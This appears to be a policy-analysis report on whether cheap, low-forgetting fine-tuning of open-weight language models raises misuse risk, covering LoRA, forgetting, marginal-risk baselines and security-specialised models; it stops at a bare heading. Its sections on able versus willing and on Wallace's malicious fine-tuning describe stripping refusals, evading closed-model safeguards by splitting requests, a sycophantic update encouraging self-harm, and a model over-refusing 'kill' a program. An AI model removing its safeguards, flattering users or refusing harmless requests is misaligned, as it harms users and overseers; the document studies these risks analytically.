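# Cheap specialisation of open-weight language models and the risk of misuse

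## What specialising an open-weight model means, and what counts as already available

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anyone who has the parameters can continue training a general model to make it better in one field, such as legal drafting, medical notes, Cantonese or computer security. This further training is called specialisation, and its cost is falling.

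People who study the misuse of AI disagree about how much cheap specialisation matters. Some hold that it adds little risk because specialised models are already widespread. Others hold that cheaper training, with fewer side effects on the rest of the model, gives more people access to dangerous abilities. Much of the disagreement comes from two phrases, "able to" and "already available", which writers use differently. Explaining them requires some background on how developers make these models.

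### Weights, release and the order of training

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number for its strength, called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to the wanted output, and the finished model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls a model open if its weights are widely available, even if a licence restricts their use or the developer keeps the training data private. A closed model stays on the developer's servers. Customers send it text and get text back, and some developers sell a limited form of further training, but customers never receive the weights.

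The developer of a closed model can put filters around it, watch for abuse, ban accounts or withdraw the model. A developer who releases a model's weights openly gives up these controls. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can modify open weights arbitrarily, run them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

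Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that it acquires most of its core knowledge at this stage. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Some developers then add mid-training, a shorter run on selected text. Next, in instruction training, developers train the model on examples of requests with good answers. Refusal training teaches it to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon.

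The stages take very different amounts of computing time. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, puts the whole effort for a model with 32 billion parameters at about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs). Pre-training and mid-training took about 47 of those days, and everything afterwards took about nine. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who specialises an open-weight model pays none of the original development costs, because the trained weights are free to download.

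### Four ways to specialise a model

The downloaded model is the starting model. There are four common ways to train it further, and they run roughly from cheap to dear.

The cheapest way to specialise a model is to leave its original weights alone and train a small set of add-on weights, whose effect is added to that of the originals. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It suits people with modest hardware because it brings "an extreme reduction in trainable parameters" (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, 2024). However, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared add-on weights with ordinary training on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, in code and mathematics, and found that add-ons of the usual small sizes learned substantially less.

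Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights by training it on a relatively small set of examples of the wanted behaviour. The question-and-answer sets in that comparison still contain tens or hundreds of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning mostly teaches a task or a way of answering.

Continued pre-training resumes next-word prediction on a large body of text from the chosen field, often billions of tokens. It gives the model the field's vocabulary and facts. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* reports that add-on weights, however large, give worse results here than training all of the model's weights, though larger ones could match full training when fine-tuning on questions and answers.

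In reinforcement learning on tasks, the model attempts problems whose results a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code that must pass its tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Nobody has to write example solutions. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into the Olmo 3 models, found that generating the attempts took up most of the time and energy in reinforcement learning.

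*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless project that used these methods together. The team wanted a model that reasons in Cantonese, a language with some 85 million speakers and very little written text, and started from Qwen3 models. Continued pre-training on 784 million tokens taught the models local knowledge and Cantonese words but not how to follow instructions, so the team transferred that ability from Qwen's own instruction-trained models. Fine-tuning then taught translation but also did some damage. The team had few examples of reasoning in Cantonese to train on, and the larger model's reasoning shrank to a tenth of its former length. Reinforcement learning repaired much of the loss and got the models to reason in Cantonese. For the smaller model, with eight billion parameters, fine-tuning took 47 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning took 441. Continued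 pre-training took 103 hours on a different kind of chip, so that figure is not exactly comparable.

The decline in reasoning is a case of forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when it is trained on something new. *Local Support Learning* (Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in a single layer of weights. Let x be a training example, α the size of the training step and g the error signal. After one step, the layer's output for an older input x′ shifts by −α g (x · x′). The product x · x′ is zero only if the two inputs are at right angles, which they seldom are, so a correction meant for Cantonese usually also changes the model's English and algebra slightly.

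How much a model forgets depends partly on the learning rate. Cheng and colleagues raised their larger model's average score on a Hong Kong test set from 67.69 to 68.47 with continued pre-training at a low rate. At more than three times that rate, the model fitted its training text more closely, but its score fell to 67.65, slightly below where it started. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that lowering the rate also reduces forgetting in full fine-tuning. In its experiments, full fine-tuning with well-chosen settings learned more and forgot less than LoRA, which trains add-on weights and has a reputation for preserving old abilities. This report uses "clean adaptation" to mean specialisation that leaves the model's other abilities largely intact, which is a matter of degree.

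### Able and willing

Everything so far concerns what a model can do, which is separate from whether it is willing to do it. "Willing" here means that the model complies when asked, and implies nothing about an inner life. Ability and willingness combine in four ways.

| | Willing | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| **Able** | Asked to translate a letter from French, the model translates it well. | Asked how to "kill" a frozen program on a laptop, the model has the answer but declines because of the word. |
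| **Unable** | Asked for a story in everyday Cantonese, the model writes one in stiff, Mandarin-flavoured prose. | Asked to fill in a Portuguese tax return, the model declines to give tax advice, and would have got the sums wrong. |

Specialisation makes a model able to do a task it could not do before, which moves it up the table. Refusal removal alters a model's weights so that it stops declining requests it was trained to decline, which moves it from right to left. Neither has the other's effect. In the tax case, a model with its refusal removed would complete the tax return but get it wrong.

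Testers can easily confuse a model's willingness with its ability, because a refusal and a failure can earn the same score. OpenAI ran into this before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. On one biology test with long written answers, the release version scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts' score. The researchers attribute the gains in biology partly to compliance and partly to new ability, so the zero didn't measure what the model could do. On tests that asked for errors in laboratory protocols, the altered model still fell short of the experts because it was limited by ability rather than willingness.

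Willingness is also easier to change than ability. Wallace and colleagues reduced refusals to nearly zero while the model kept its performance on a general science test. Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and mention that thousands of open text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation. Developers can instead try to limit ability by filtering a subject out of the pre-training text. The effect seems to last better when the filter covers a whole field of science, though results so far are mixed. Filtering does not durably teach a model to refuse.

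In practice the two movements can overlap. Casper and colleagues list benign fine-tuning among the things that have brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe when released. Someone who specialises a model for an innocent purpose may unintentionally make it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Moving up the table also does not show what the ability is for. Much of it is dual-use, meaning that it can serve good ends or be misused for bad ones. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the owner who wants to fix them and the attacker who wants to exploit them. Wallace and colleagues note that dangerous ability could come from training aimed at harm, or as a by-product of training for general science or ordinary security skills.

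### Marginal risk in six steps

A specialised model may be able, willing and open to misuse and still leave the world about as dangerous as it was, for example if it gives out information that anyone can read on Wikipedia. The relevant measure is marginal risk, which is the risk that a release or a method adds to what people could already do without it. Most of the later debate draws on a framework from Kapoor and colleagues, who adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. They tried its six steps on the automated search for software flaws.

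1. **Identify the threat.** Who would do what, and with what resources? Here attackers use tools to search programs for flaws they can exploit. They may be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. **Establish the existing risk, without open models.** Attackers have had automatic flaw-finders for years, including tools that bombard a program with odd inputs until something breaks. They also start with an advantage, since they need one flaw and the defender has to close all of them.
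3. **Establish the existing defences.** Firms build their protection in layers, run the same search tools on their own software first, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In early 2024 the authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer in this respect, because a provider cannot easily tell a legitimate request to find flaws from a malicious one.
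5. **Ask how easily society can defend against the new risk.** Language models also help defenders, for instance by extending the reach of flaw-finding tools and by explaining what a piece of malicious software does.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools, that they invest in using them, and that better models don't tip the balance towards attackers.

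They judged the marginal risk to be low. Using the same six steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about faked sexual images of real people, where open image models had already done a great deal of harm and defences looked weak. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete. Those six may still be right, but on their own they could not show that open models had added to the risk.

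The verdict on software flaws is out of date. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues describe AI agents that find previously unknown flaws, and cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations. That evidence covers AI in general and doesn't settle how much risk open models add, but the fourth step needs a new answer, and the assumptions in the sixth look weaker than they did. As its authors acknowledge, the framework also does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of.

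### Four meanings of "already available"

Any claim that a model adds something needs a comparison baseline, meaning the existing tools and models it is compared with. Arguments about specialisation tend to go wrong here because an ability can be "already available" in at least four senses.

Suppose someone specialises a small open-weight model in checking code. Given 100 programs with one planted flaw each, the model finds 40 of the flaws (the numbers are invented). Was that ability already available?

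An ability that a model shows after specialisation may have been latent in the same weights. Suppose the specialised model finds 40 software flaws, while the starting model finds only 10 at the first attempt but 35 when a patient user rewords the request and lets it try many times. Training has then let the model find five more flaws than the starting model could already find, and made the others much easier to get. If the starting model still finds only 10 after rewording and repeated attempts, training has added 30.

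The capability may have been present in another open model. If a larger model that is free to download finds 45, the specialised model adds nothing in this sense, except perhaps that it runs on a cheaper computer. OpenAI relied on this sense when it released gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology evaluations another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, and concludes that the release was unlikely to advance the state of the art among open models by much.

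The capability may already have been present in a closed model, behind safeguards. If that model finds 80, whether a would-be attacker has access to them depends on how well the safeguards hold. Wallace and colleagues took a pessimistic view of the safeguards. They compared gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that does not refuse, as an upper bound on what an attacker could get by tricking the public version or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. Bengio and colleagues report that attempts to get round safeguards still succeed fairly often, though less often than they used to. Even a successful attacker leaves a trail on someone else's server, unlike the user of an open model.

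A skilled person may also have already had the ability without the model. If a professional code reviewer might find 90 flaws, a model that finds 40 adds nothing for a government agency that employs many such reviewers, but nearly all 40 are a gain for a beginner who would have found two. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses this kind of baseline. It first estimates the risk from each type of attacker assuming that AI plays no significant part, and then adds the effect of AI.

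So the same model with the same score can add 38 flaws, 30, five or none. Each figure is correct for a different attacker, which is why the first of the six steps is to establish who the attacker is and what he already has. A beginner with no money and no patience gets little help from knowing that a professional could do better, or that the weights would have produced the answer on the fiftieth attempt.

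If developers compare each new model with those already available, the baseline rises with every release. Ten releases that each improve on the last by 5 per cent produce a total improvement of 63 per cent, though each could pass as a marginal change. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope and singles out open-weight releases as a case where developers should not rely on this comparison. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar complaint and adds that developers use different baselines.

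A fixed baseline, such as a person with a search engine, doesn't drift. But measuring against it attributes to the newest model everything that older models had already made possible, including models that can no longer be withdrawn. Using both fixed and moving baselines would show the total increase and each model's share of it, but would take more measurement than is now usual. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

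## The case that specialisation adds little to what is already in circulation

Researchers who publish a new way of training language models often have to state whether someone could misuse it. A common answer is that the models and methods were public already. It seldom runs to more than a sentence or two, but written out in full it is an argument with three premises:

1. People already specialise open-weight models on a large scale, for computer security as well as for harmless fields.
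2. The new method gets roughly as far as existing methods or models do.
3. A method's risk is the difference it makes to what people could do without it.

Therefore the new method adds little risk.

The second and third premises would be enough without the first. The first answers the objection that a technique can go unused for years after publication, in which case its publication matters little. If thousands of people have already specialised open models, any misuse this permits should already be possible.

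*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), a legal paper on rules that apply to models trained with at least a certain amount of computing, reports similar reasoning in policy. It describes a common view that fine-tuning needs no immediate oversight because it is useful and widespread and has little effect on general abilities. It also notes that fine-tuning can considerably change how a model performs on narrow tasks, and someone misusing a model may need it for only one such task.

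### How authors of training papers use the argument

Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) state the argument most clearly in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*. They train a model with ordinary LoRA on 3,865 number theory problems, then apply the resulting weight changes to only 14 of its 34 layers, the ones that respond most specifically to number theory. In their impact statement, they accept that people could use such editing to strengthen harmful abilities, but call the method "no more dual-use than LoRA fine-tuning itself, which is widely available", and offer no evidence beyond that availability.

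Lei and colleagues' own results make the claim harder to accept. When they applied the changes to every layer, accuracy in number theory rose from 29.6 to 30.0 per cent, and none of the seven mathematical subjects they tested improved significantly. When they changed only the 14 chosen layers, it reached 39.4 per cent, five subjects improved significantly and none got significantly worse. So the method may be dual-use in the same way as LoRA and still improve accuracy much more with the same training. However, the results come from one four-billion-parameter model, and LoRA training that teaches a model almost nothing about its own subject may have gone badly. A more careful LoRA user might have closed the gap. The second premise depends on a comparison with carefully tuned LoRA, which isn't among the three baselines they used.

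*Two is better than one* (2026) presents a reinforcement-learning method for mathematics and code. The paper marks the question about broader impacts as not applicable, on the grounds that the method adds no capability "beyond what is already accessible from the underlying Qwen2.5 base models". The method was tested on school and competition mathematics and on predicting the output of code. As the paper points out, none of these leads directly to harm, but someone else could try the method on other subjects. If training improved the model's results and the capability was already accessible, it must have been latent in the weights, and the impact statement gives no evidence of that.

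*On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which fine-tunes models to detect offensive language in Danish, makes a more modest version of this argument. The authors acknowledge that the same techniques could help people produce such language or get it past a filter, but judge the benefits to be greater, "especially as the underlying models and methods are already publicly available". Prior availability is only one of their reasons for thinking that the benefits outweigh the risks. They also chose a licence for their code that forbids those misuses, which suggests they thought the release could add something to what was already available.

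*The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) gives the shortest version of the argument. In response to a question about safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse, the paper states that it used an open-source model, "which will pose no such risks". This leaves out the second premise. That the starting model is public does not show what further training did to it.

The evidence is this thin partly because of the checklist that authors fill in for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Under its guidance, they need not point out that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks could help people train deepfake generators faster. *Geometry Conflict* (2026), a paper on forgetting, reprints this guidance but discusses the possible misuse of easier training anyway. A paper on number theory or Danish insults can't reasonably be expected to include a full threat analysis, but without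 one, these statements show how common the argument is and are hardly evidence that it is correct.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) reviews the use of language models in penetration testing, which means probing a system for ways to break in, normally with the owner's consent. It compares these models to Metasploit, an open-source testing framework that has been widely used for years although attackers can use it too. The review is also limited to training exercises and publicly disclosed flaws. Prior availability is a strong defence of a review, because a review repeats what others have published. Anyone who uses the same defence for a new training method has to show that its results were already available too.

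### What is in circulation

The first premise is easy to support outside security. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open model projects, found that teams build on existing models because it is cheaper and lets them spend their money on what those models cover badly. AI Singapore did this for Southeast Asian languages, the SpeakLeash Foundation for Polish, and the Typhoon project for Thai.

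*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) ranks text models on Hugging Face by number of derivatives, covering models of one to two billion parameters released since September 2024. Four of these models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B, Qwen3-1.7B and a small DeepSeek model) together had about 2,700 tagged derivatives, or nearly 700 each on average. A keyword filter cut the total to about 1,300. These four are among the most popular models of their size, so the average for an ordinary model must be lower.

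Developers have also built models specialised for security. The table draws mainly on a comparison in *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026), which compiled the figures from technical reports and the developers' own descriptions.

| Model | Starting model | Text for continued pre-training | Examples for fine-tuning | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMUS (Trend Micro) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | About 2.75 billion tokens | 835 | Weights, data |
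| Foundation-Sec-8B (Cisco) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.1 billion tokens | About 28,000, in a later version | Weights |
| Lily-Cybersecurity-7B | Mistral, 7 billion | None | 22,000 | Weights |
| DeepHat | Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion, for its forerunner WhiteRabbitNeo-V2 | None | Over a million | Weights |
| RedSage | Qwen3, 8 billion | 11.7 billion tokens, plus 850 million from selected sources | 266,000 | Weights, data, code |

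New security models keep appearing. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) introduces two more, and reports that CyberPal 2.0 adds worked reasoning to security instructions that its makers had built from expert sources.

RedSage is the most open of the five in the table. Its makers filtered a huge public collection of web pages for security content, mixed in general educational text to limit forgetting, and added material such as security frameworks, manuals and penetration-testing write-ups. They then used language models to turn the selected documents into conversations between a user and an expert. Nearly 39,000 of the 266,000 conversations are about offensive skills. The model scored up to 5.59 points higher than the comparison models on security tests and up to 5.05 points higher on general ones. Because the data and code are public, anyone who wants to build another security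 model can reuse them instead of starting over.

### Foundation-Sec-8B in detail

Cisco's model shows what an ordinary, well-resourced effort achieved in 2025. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, started from the eight-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1. They crawled more than four tebibytes of raw material from the web, extracted the text, used a small classifier to select documents about security, and removed duplicates and personal information. This left just under 25 gibibytes of text, about 0.6 per cent of the original volume. They repeated good material on attackers' tactics and techniques to give it more weight in training. The final dataset contained 5.1 billion tokens for continued pre-training.

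Four security tests and one general test gave these average scores, in per cent:

| Test | Llama 3.1-8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1-70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on threat intelligence | 62.3 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 67.0 |
| Matching known flaws to their root cause | 63.0 | 72.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| CyberMetric (general security questions) | 84.8 | 84.8 | 91.8 | 88.9 |
| SecBench (security knowledge and reasoning) | 73.5 | 72.3 | 83.2 | 80.0 |
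| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.7 | 59.3 | – | – |

Foundation-Sec-8B gained nine points on root causes and about four on threat intelligence. It gained nothing on CyberMetric, slipped slightly on SecBench and lost 2.4 points of general knowledge. Someone who holds the three-premise argument would point to Llama 3.1-70B, which was already free to download and did about as well or better on every security test. On these tests, Foundation-Sec-8B made almost no difference for people whose computers could run the 70B model. It helped people limited to an eight-billion-parameter model, but only on two of the four security tests.

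Cisco put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download but did not release the training data. It built the model on one of Meta's Llama models, whose licence conditions the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as restrictive. Cisco later released an instruction-following version, described in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), and a reasoning version, described in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026).

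Kassianik and colleagues give a reason for the release that resembles the third premise. Serious attackers, they write, already have the computing power and data to train their own private models, while defenders struggle with the restrictions on commercial ones. That may well be true of a state agency or a large criminal group, but it doesn't cover an attacker who could never have trained a model and can now download one.

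### What the counts leave out

The number of derivatives does not measure how capable they are. Han and Takahashi tested seven altered versions of Llama-3.2-1B against Meta's instruction-trained version, and all seven did worse on general knowledge and reasoning, by 2 to 12 points. Some may still have improved at their specialised task, which the general tests would not measure.

The same doubt applies to models labelled as security models. WhiteRabbitNeo-V2 was among the earliest open ones, and its makers built it for offensive work and to comply with requests that other models decline. Yet in tests by Kassianik and colleagues, it scored about the same as the Llama models it was built from. On threat intelligence, the smaller version scored 62.9 per cent against Llama's 62.3, and the larger scored 68.0 against 67.8. Those tests measure knowledge, so it may have been better at practical attacks.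 But a count of specialised security models on Hugging Face would include it either way.

The counts also don't show whether anyone has specialised the strongest open-weight models. Han and Takahashi's census stops at two billion parameters, and most models in the security table have seven or eight billion. The open-weight models that compete with closed ones are far larger. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tests how well models use threat intelligence to write rules that detect attacks. Its open-weight models include DeepSeek-v4-pro and Qwen3.8-2.4T, whose name suggests 2.4 trillion parameters, about 300 times as many as RedSage has. On each of the study's own measures, the best open-weight and the best closed model were within 0.04 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. A thousand derivatives of a tiny model are weak evidence of what a specialised version of one of these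 larger models could do.

Many of the security models are also meant for analysts, who read threat reports, sort alerts and look up known flaws. In all four security tests for Foundation-Sec-8B, the model picks from fixed answers. Putting a known flaw in the right category is useful to a defender, but it is a very different task from breaking into a system.

People who make the argument have a reasonable reply to the point about size. The methods are public and work on more than one size of model, so someone could specialise a very large model even if nobody has published one. WhiteRabbitNeo-V2 already had a 70-billion-parameter version, and RedSage's data would also work for a larger starting model. If the best general open-weight models already match closed ones at security work, an attacker may not even need a specialised model. They can also point to the harmful derivatives already in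 circulation, which the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (2025) describes as numerous.

The reply is stronger for people with money than for others. Training a very large model takes hardware that most people don't have, and even RedSage needed 32 data-centre GPUs for its continued pre-training. A method that made such training much cheaper would let people afford an option they now have only in theory. The weakness of the existing derivatives also counts against the argument as much as for it. If most of them are poor, specialisation has added little so far, but a method that worked well could more easily improve on what is available.

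A further reply concerns benefits. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, defenders can inspect and adapt open-weight models and run them on their own machines, which speeds up their response to attacks and makes them less dependent on a few closed providers. Suryanto and colleagues add that security staff often cannot send sensitive data to an outside company, and that millions of security jobs are unfilled. These are good reasons to publish specialised models, but they support the claim that the benefits outweigh the risk, not the claim that specialisation adds little risk.

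### What the other two premises would need

Testing the second premise requires a fair comparison between the new method and the best existing one. Both should start from the same model, with the same data and budget, and researchers should tune both with equal care. The tests should include the field where misuse is a concern, since equal results in algebra don't guarantee equal results in finding software flaws. They should also measure what the model forgets, because a method that reaches the same score with less forgetting produces a better model.

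A specialised model that only matches an existing one may still matter if it is cheaper to run. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-32B that researchers fine-tuned on write-ups of capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which a player proves a break-in by finding a hidden string. It scored 13.1 percentage points higher than its starting model across three standard sets of tasks, about level with Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with DeepSeek-V3-0324, which anyone can download. On the score alone, the second premise holds, since an open-weight model could already do this. But the specialised model was substantially cheaper to run, so more people could use the ability, or use it more often. The score also needs some caution because, according to the survey, write-ups and test tasks can come from overlapping competitions, so the model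 may have seen some of the answers.

The third premise needs a baseline that fits the attacker. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier in biological risk, though it might add some new capability. That comparison doesn't fit an attacker who can't use the frontier models. The difference specialisation makes also has to include how many people gain an ability, not only how far the ability goes. Finally, the premise requires that the differences stay small when added together, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that they may not.

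The permanence of open releases supports the third premise, since withholding a new method leaves every older open model and method available. But this applies only to the open part of the baseline. If a paper reports that its method merely matches a closed model, the provider of that model can later tighten its safeguards or withdraw it, and the open version will then offer something no longer available elsewhere.

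## The case that cheaper and cleaner adaptation lowers the barriers to misuse

An ability can be publicly available and still cost too much for most of the people who would misuse it. People who make the three-premise argument focus on whether a way to get the ability already exists, while their opponents focus on its cost and the quality of the resulting model. If the price falls, or the model gets better at the same price, more people can get a useful model, even if all the methods have been public for years.

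### The argument in 2023

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*. They ran no experiments. Their main example was a small group that wants to carry out a chemical attack. They accepted that 2023 models did not seem to help with this, so their argument was mostly about later models. They defined risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability, and discussed only hazard, which is how severe and how common the sources of harm are. More hazard therefore means more risk only if people do not also become less exposed to it or better protected.

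The argument starts with people who already want to do harm. Let B be what such a person expects to gain from an attempt, and C the combined burden of money, effort and the risk of getting caught. The person goes ahead if B is greater than C. Training methods do not affect B, which depends on the person's motives, but suppose cheaper fine-tuning lowers C by some amount d. Most of the group may still decide against an attempt, and those who would have acted anyway still will. The argument requires only that there are some people for whom B fell short of C by less than d, because they will now go ahead.

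Cheaper fine-tuning could also help the people trying to stop attackers, which would raise C again. Chan and colleagues think this effect is smaller. To deter attacks, a state has to identify attackers and punish them. Identifying them is hard mainly because there are too few sensors in the right places, which a better model doesn't fix, and punishing someone abroad is a problem of jurisdiction. States can also afford to build models at today's prices. Chan and colleagues admit that computer security may be different because defenders can use the same flaw-finding models, so total damage could fall even if attacks increase.

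A bigger weakness is that money may not be what stops these people. Specialising a model also takes technical skill and training data. Chan and colleagues expect programming to be a minor obstacle because there are so many free tutorials and software tools, but they call data a significant uncertainty in their analysis. Lower computing costs do not help someone who lacks data. How much is available depends heavily on the field, and some expert knowledge was never written down.

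They also discuss ways to share the cost. People could pool their computers to train one model, or they could each specialise a copy of the same starting model in one skill and then combine the copies. With these methods, they worry less about attackers than about oversight, because scattered and perhaps anonymous developers could produce so many capable models that no one would have the time or money to test them all.

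Chan and colleagues concluded in a NeurIPS workshop abstract that more accessible fine-tuning "will likely increase hazard", but used "may" in the abstract of the longer paper. "May" is the better word because they had no data on how many people are just below the threshold.

One objection is that training gets cheaper every year, so any ability will eventually reach everyone and a better fine-tuning method only brings the date forward. The reply is that the delay is long and worth having, because society could use it to prepare. Suppose a model costs 100 million dollars to train from scratch and the cost halves every nine months, a rate taken from research on computer vision. The cost would then take about 12 years to fall to 1,000 dollars. A method that cuts the cost to a tenth would bring that date forward by about 30 months.

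That calculation covers people who train a model from scratch, which nobody has to do now that developers give away models close to the best closed ones. The wait for a good starting model is far shorter than 12 years. People still have to pay to specialise that model, so more of the argument now depends on how much that costs.

### Forgetting as a hidden price

Someone who specialises a model pays for the computing and, if the training causes forgetting, must also either accept a worse model or pay to repair it.

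The damage can be severe. Ben-Kish and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary add-on weights on three subjects in turn, beginning with translation into Igbo, a language spoken in Nigeria. After the Igbo training alone, its scores in mathematics, coding and following instructions fell by 44 per cent. Its score on a cybersecurity test fell by 11 per cent, although the training had nothing to do with security.

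Difficult tasks require many abilities at once. A model that helps someone break into a system has to plan, run tools, interpret the results and change course when something fails. If security training adds facts but damages the model's reasoning or tool use, the specialised model may be less useful to an attacker than the original. As long as crude training had this effect, it provided some unintended protection against misuse.

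Larger models tend to forget less obviously. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Thomson* how the information company Thomson Reuters built its own models for legal work from open-weight ones. They write that large models usually lose particular abilities slowly, which is hard to detect without repeated testing across many subjects. Further training on general material can restore these abilities, but the cost grows with the damage, and they think it could be more than many institutions can afford. A lone attacker would presumably find this even harder to afford.

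Even harmless fine-tuning can make a model forget some of its refusals, as Stanford HAI (2024) also found, which helps people who want to misuse it. A method that preserves old behaviour might therefore preserve refusals too, at least outside the subject of the new training. This offers little protection, since people can still remove refusals separately.

### Rehearsal, restraint and merging

The oldest remedy is rehearsal, which means mixing material of the old kind into the new training. The old material pulls the model back towards what it knew while it learns the new subject. People who download a model rarely have the data its developer used, so they have to find a substitute. Chen and colleagues divided their mid-training text roughly equally among company documents, rewritten versions of those documents, and general material for rehearsal. In trial runs, replacing a public collection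 of general material with a more carefully selected one raised coding scores by an average of 5.4 points.

Trainers can also limit how much the weights change by taking smaller steps, stopping earlier or training only a small set of add-on weights. Chen and colleagues found that each method reduced forgetting but reduced learning by about as much. After the later stages of training, none of the models trained in these ways beat one that had skipped mid-training.

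They had more success by training hard and then going part of the way back, which is known as model merging. If w₀ stands for the weights before mid-training and w₁ for the weights after it, the merged weights are

w = (1 − λ) w₀ + λ w₁

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. A low λ keeps most of the old model. One might expect this to give the same compromise as gentler training, but it did better. Strong training followed by a low λ gave better results than restrained training, both in the target field and on general tests. The arithmetic itself is trivial, so anyone who has both sets of weights can do it.

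### Local Support Learning

Ben-Kish and colleagues published a different remedy, Local Support Learning, in October 2026. It needs no old training data. To keep corrections for the new subject from spilling over into everything else, they leave the original weights alone, train add-on weights in the usual way, and put a gate in front of each add-on. The output of a layer for an input x becomes

W x + a(x) A x

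where W is the original weights, A is the add-on, and a(x) is 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. For an input that has nothing to do with the new subject, the gate should be closed. The second term then vanishes and the layer behaves exactly as it did before.

Deciding when to open the gate is the hard part, because nobody can show it everything the model learned earlier. The method fits two statistical descriptions to the inputs that reach each layer, a narrow one from the new training text and a broad one from a sample of general text. A million tokens is enough for the general sample. The gate opens if an input is more likely under the narrow description than under the broad one. Likelihood under the narrow description drops quickly as inputs differ from the new material, so the gate tends to stay closed for anything unfamiliar.

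On general tasks, the gate mistakenly opens for about 16 per cent of tokens, or 5 per cent if it takes the neighbouring tokens into account. Even so, it preserved most of the model's original performance in mathematics, coding and following instructions. The model kept 76.6 per cent of that performance with add-on weights and no gate, 96.6 per cent with the gate, and 98.8 per cent when the gate also took neighbouring tokens into account. The model still learned the new subjects, which were Igbo translation, chemistry and cybersecurity.

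Training with this method takes about 1.64 times as long as with ordinary add-on weights, a modest increase. With ordinary add-ons, the learning rate, the size of the add-on and the amount of data per step all affect how much the model forgets, so getting a good result takes skill or many attempts. Ben-Kish and colleagues varied all three with this method and found little effect on what the model retained. If that holds generally, people will need less expertise to specialise a model without damaging it. Chan and colleagues thought expertise was one of the barriers that would remain even if computing became cheaper.

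The comparison somewhat favours the method. Ben-Kish and colleagues tuned every method for the best score on the new subject and ignored forgetting, whereas a careful user of ordinary add-ons would have accepted less learning to keep more of the old abilities. The comparison also leaves out rehearsal, which Ben-Kish and colleagues considered impractical because nobody can store a representative sample of the pre-training data, yet Chen and colleagues got good results with substitute material. The largest model Ben-Kish and colleagues tested has seven billion parameters, and their cybersecurity test, like those for Foundation-Sec-8B, is multiple choice.

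### Thomson

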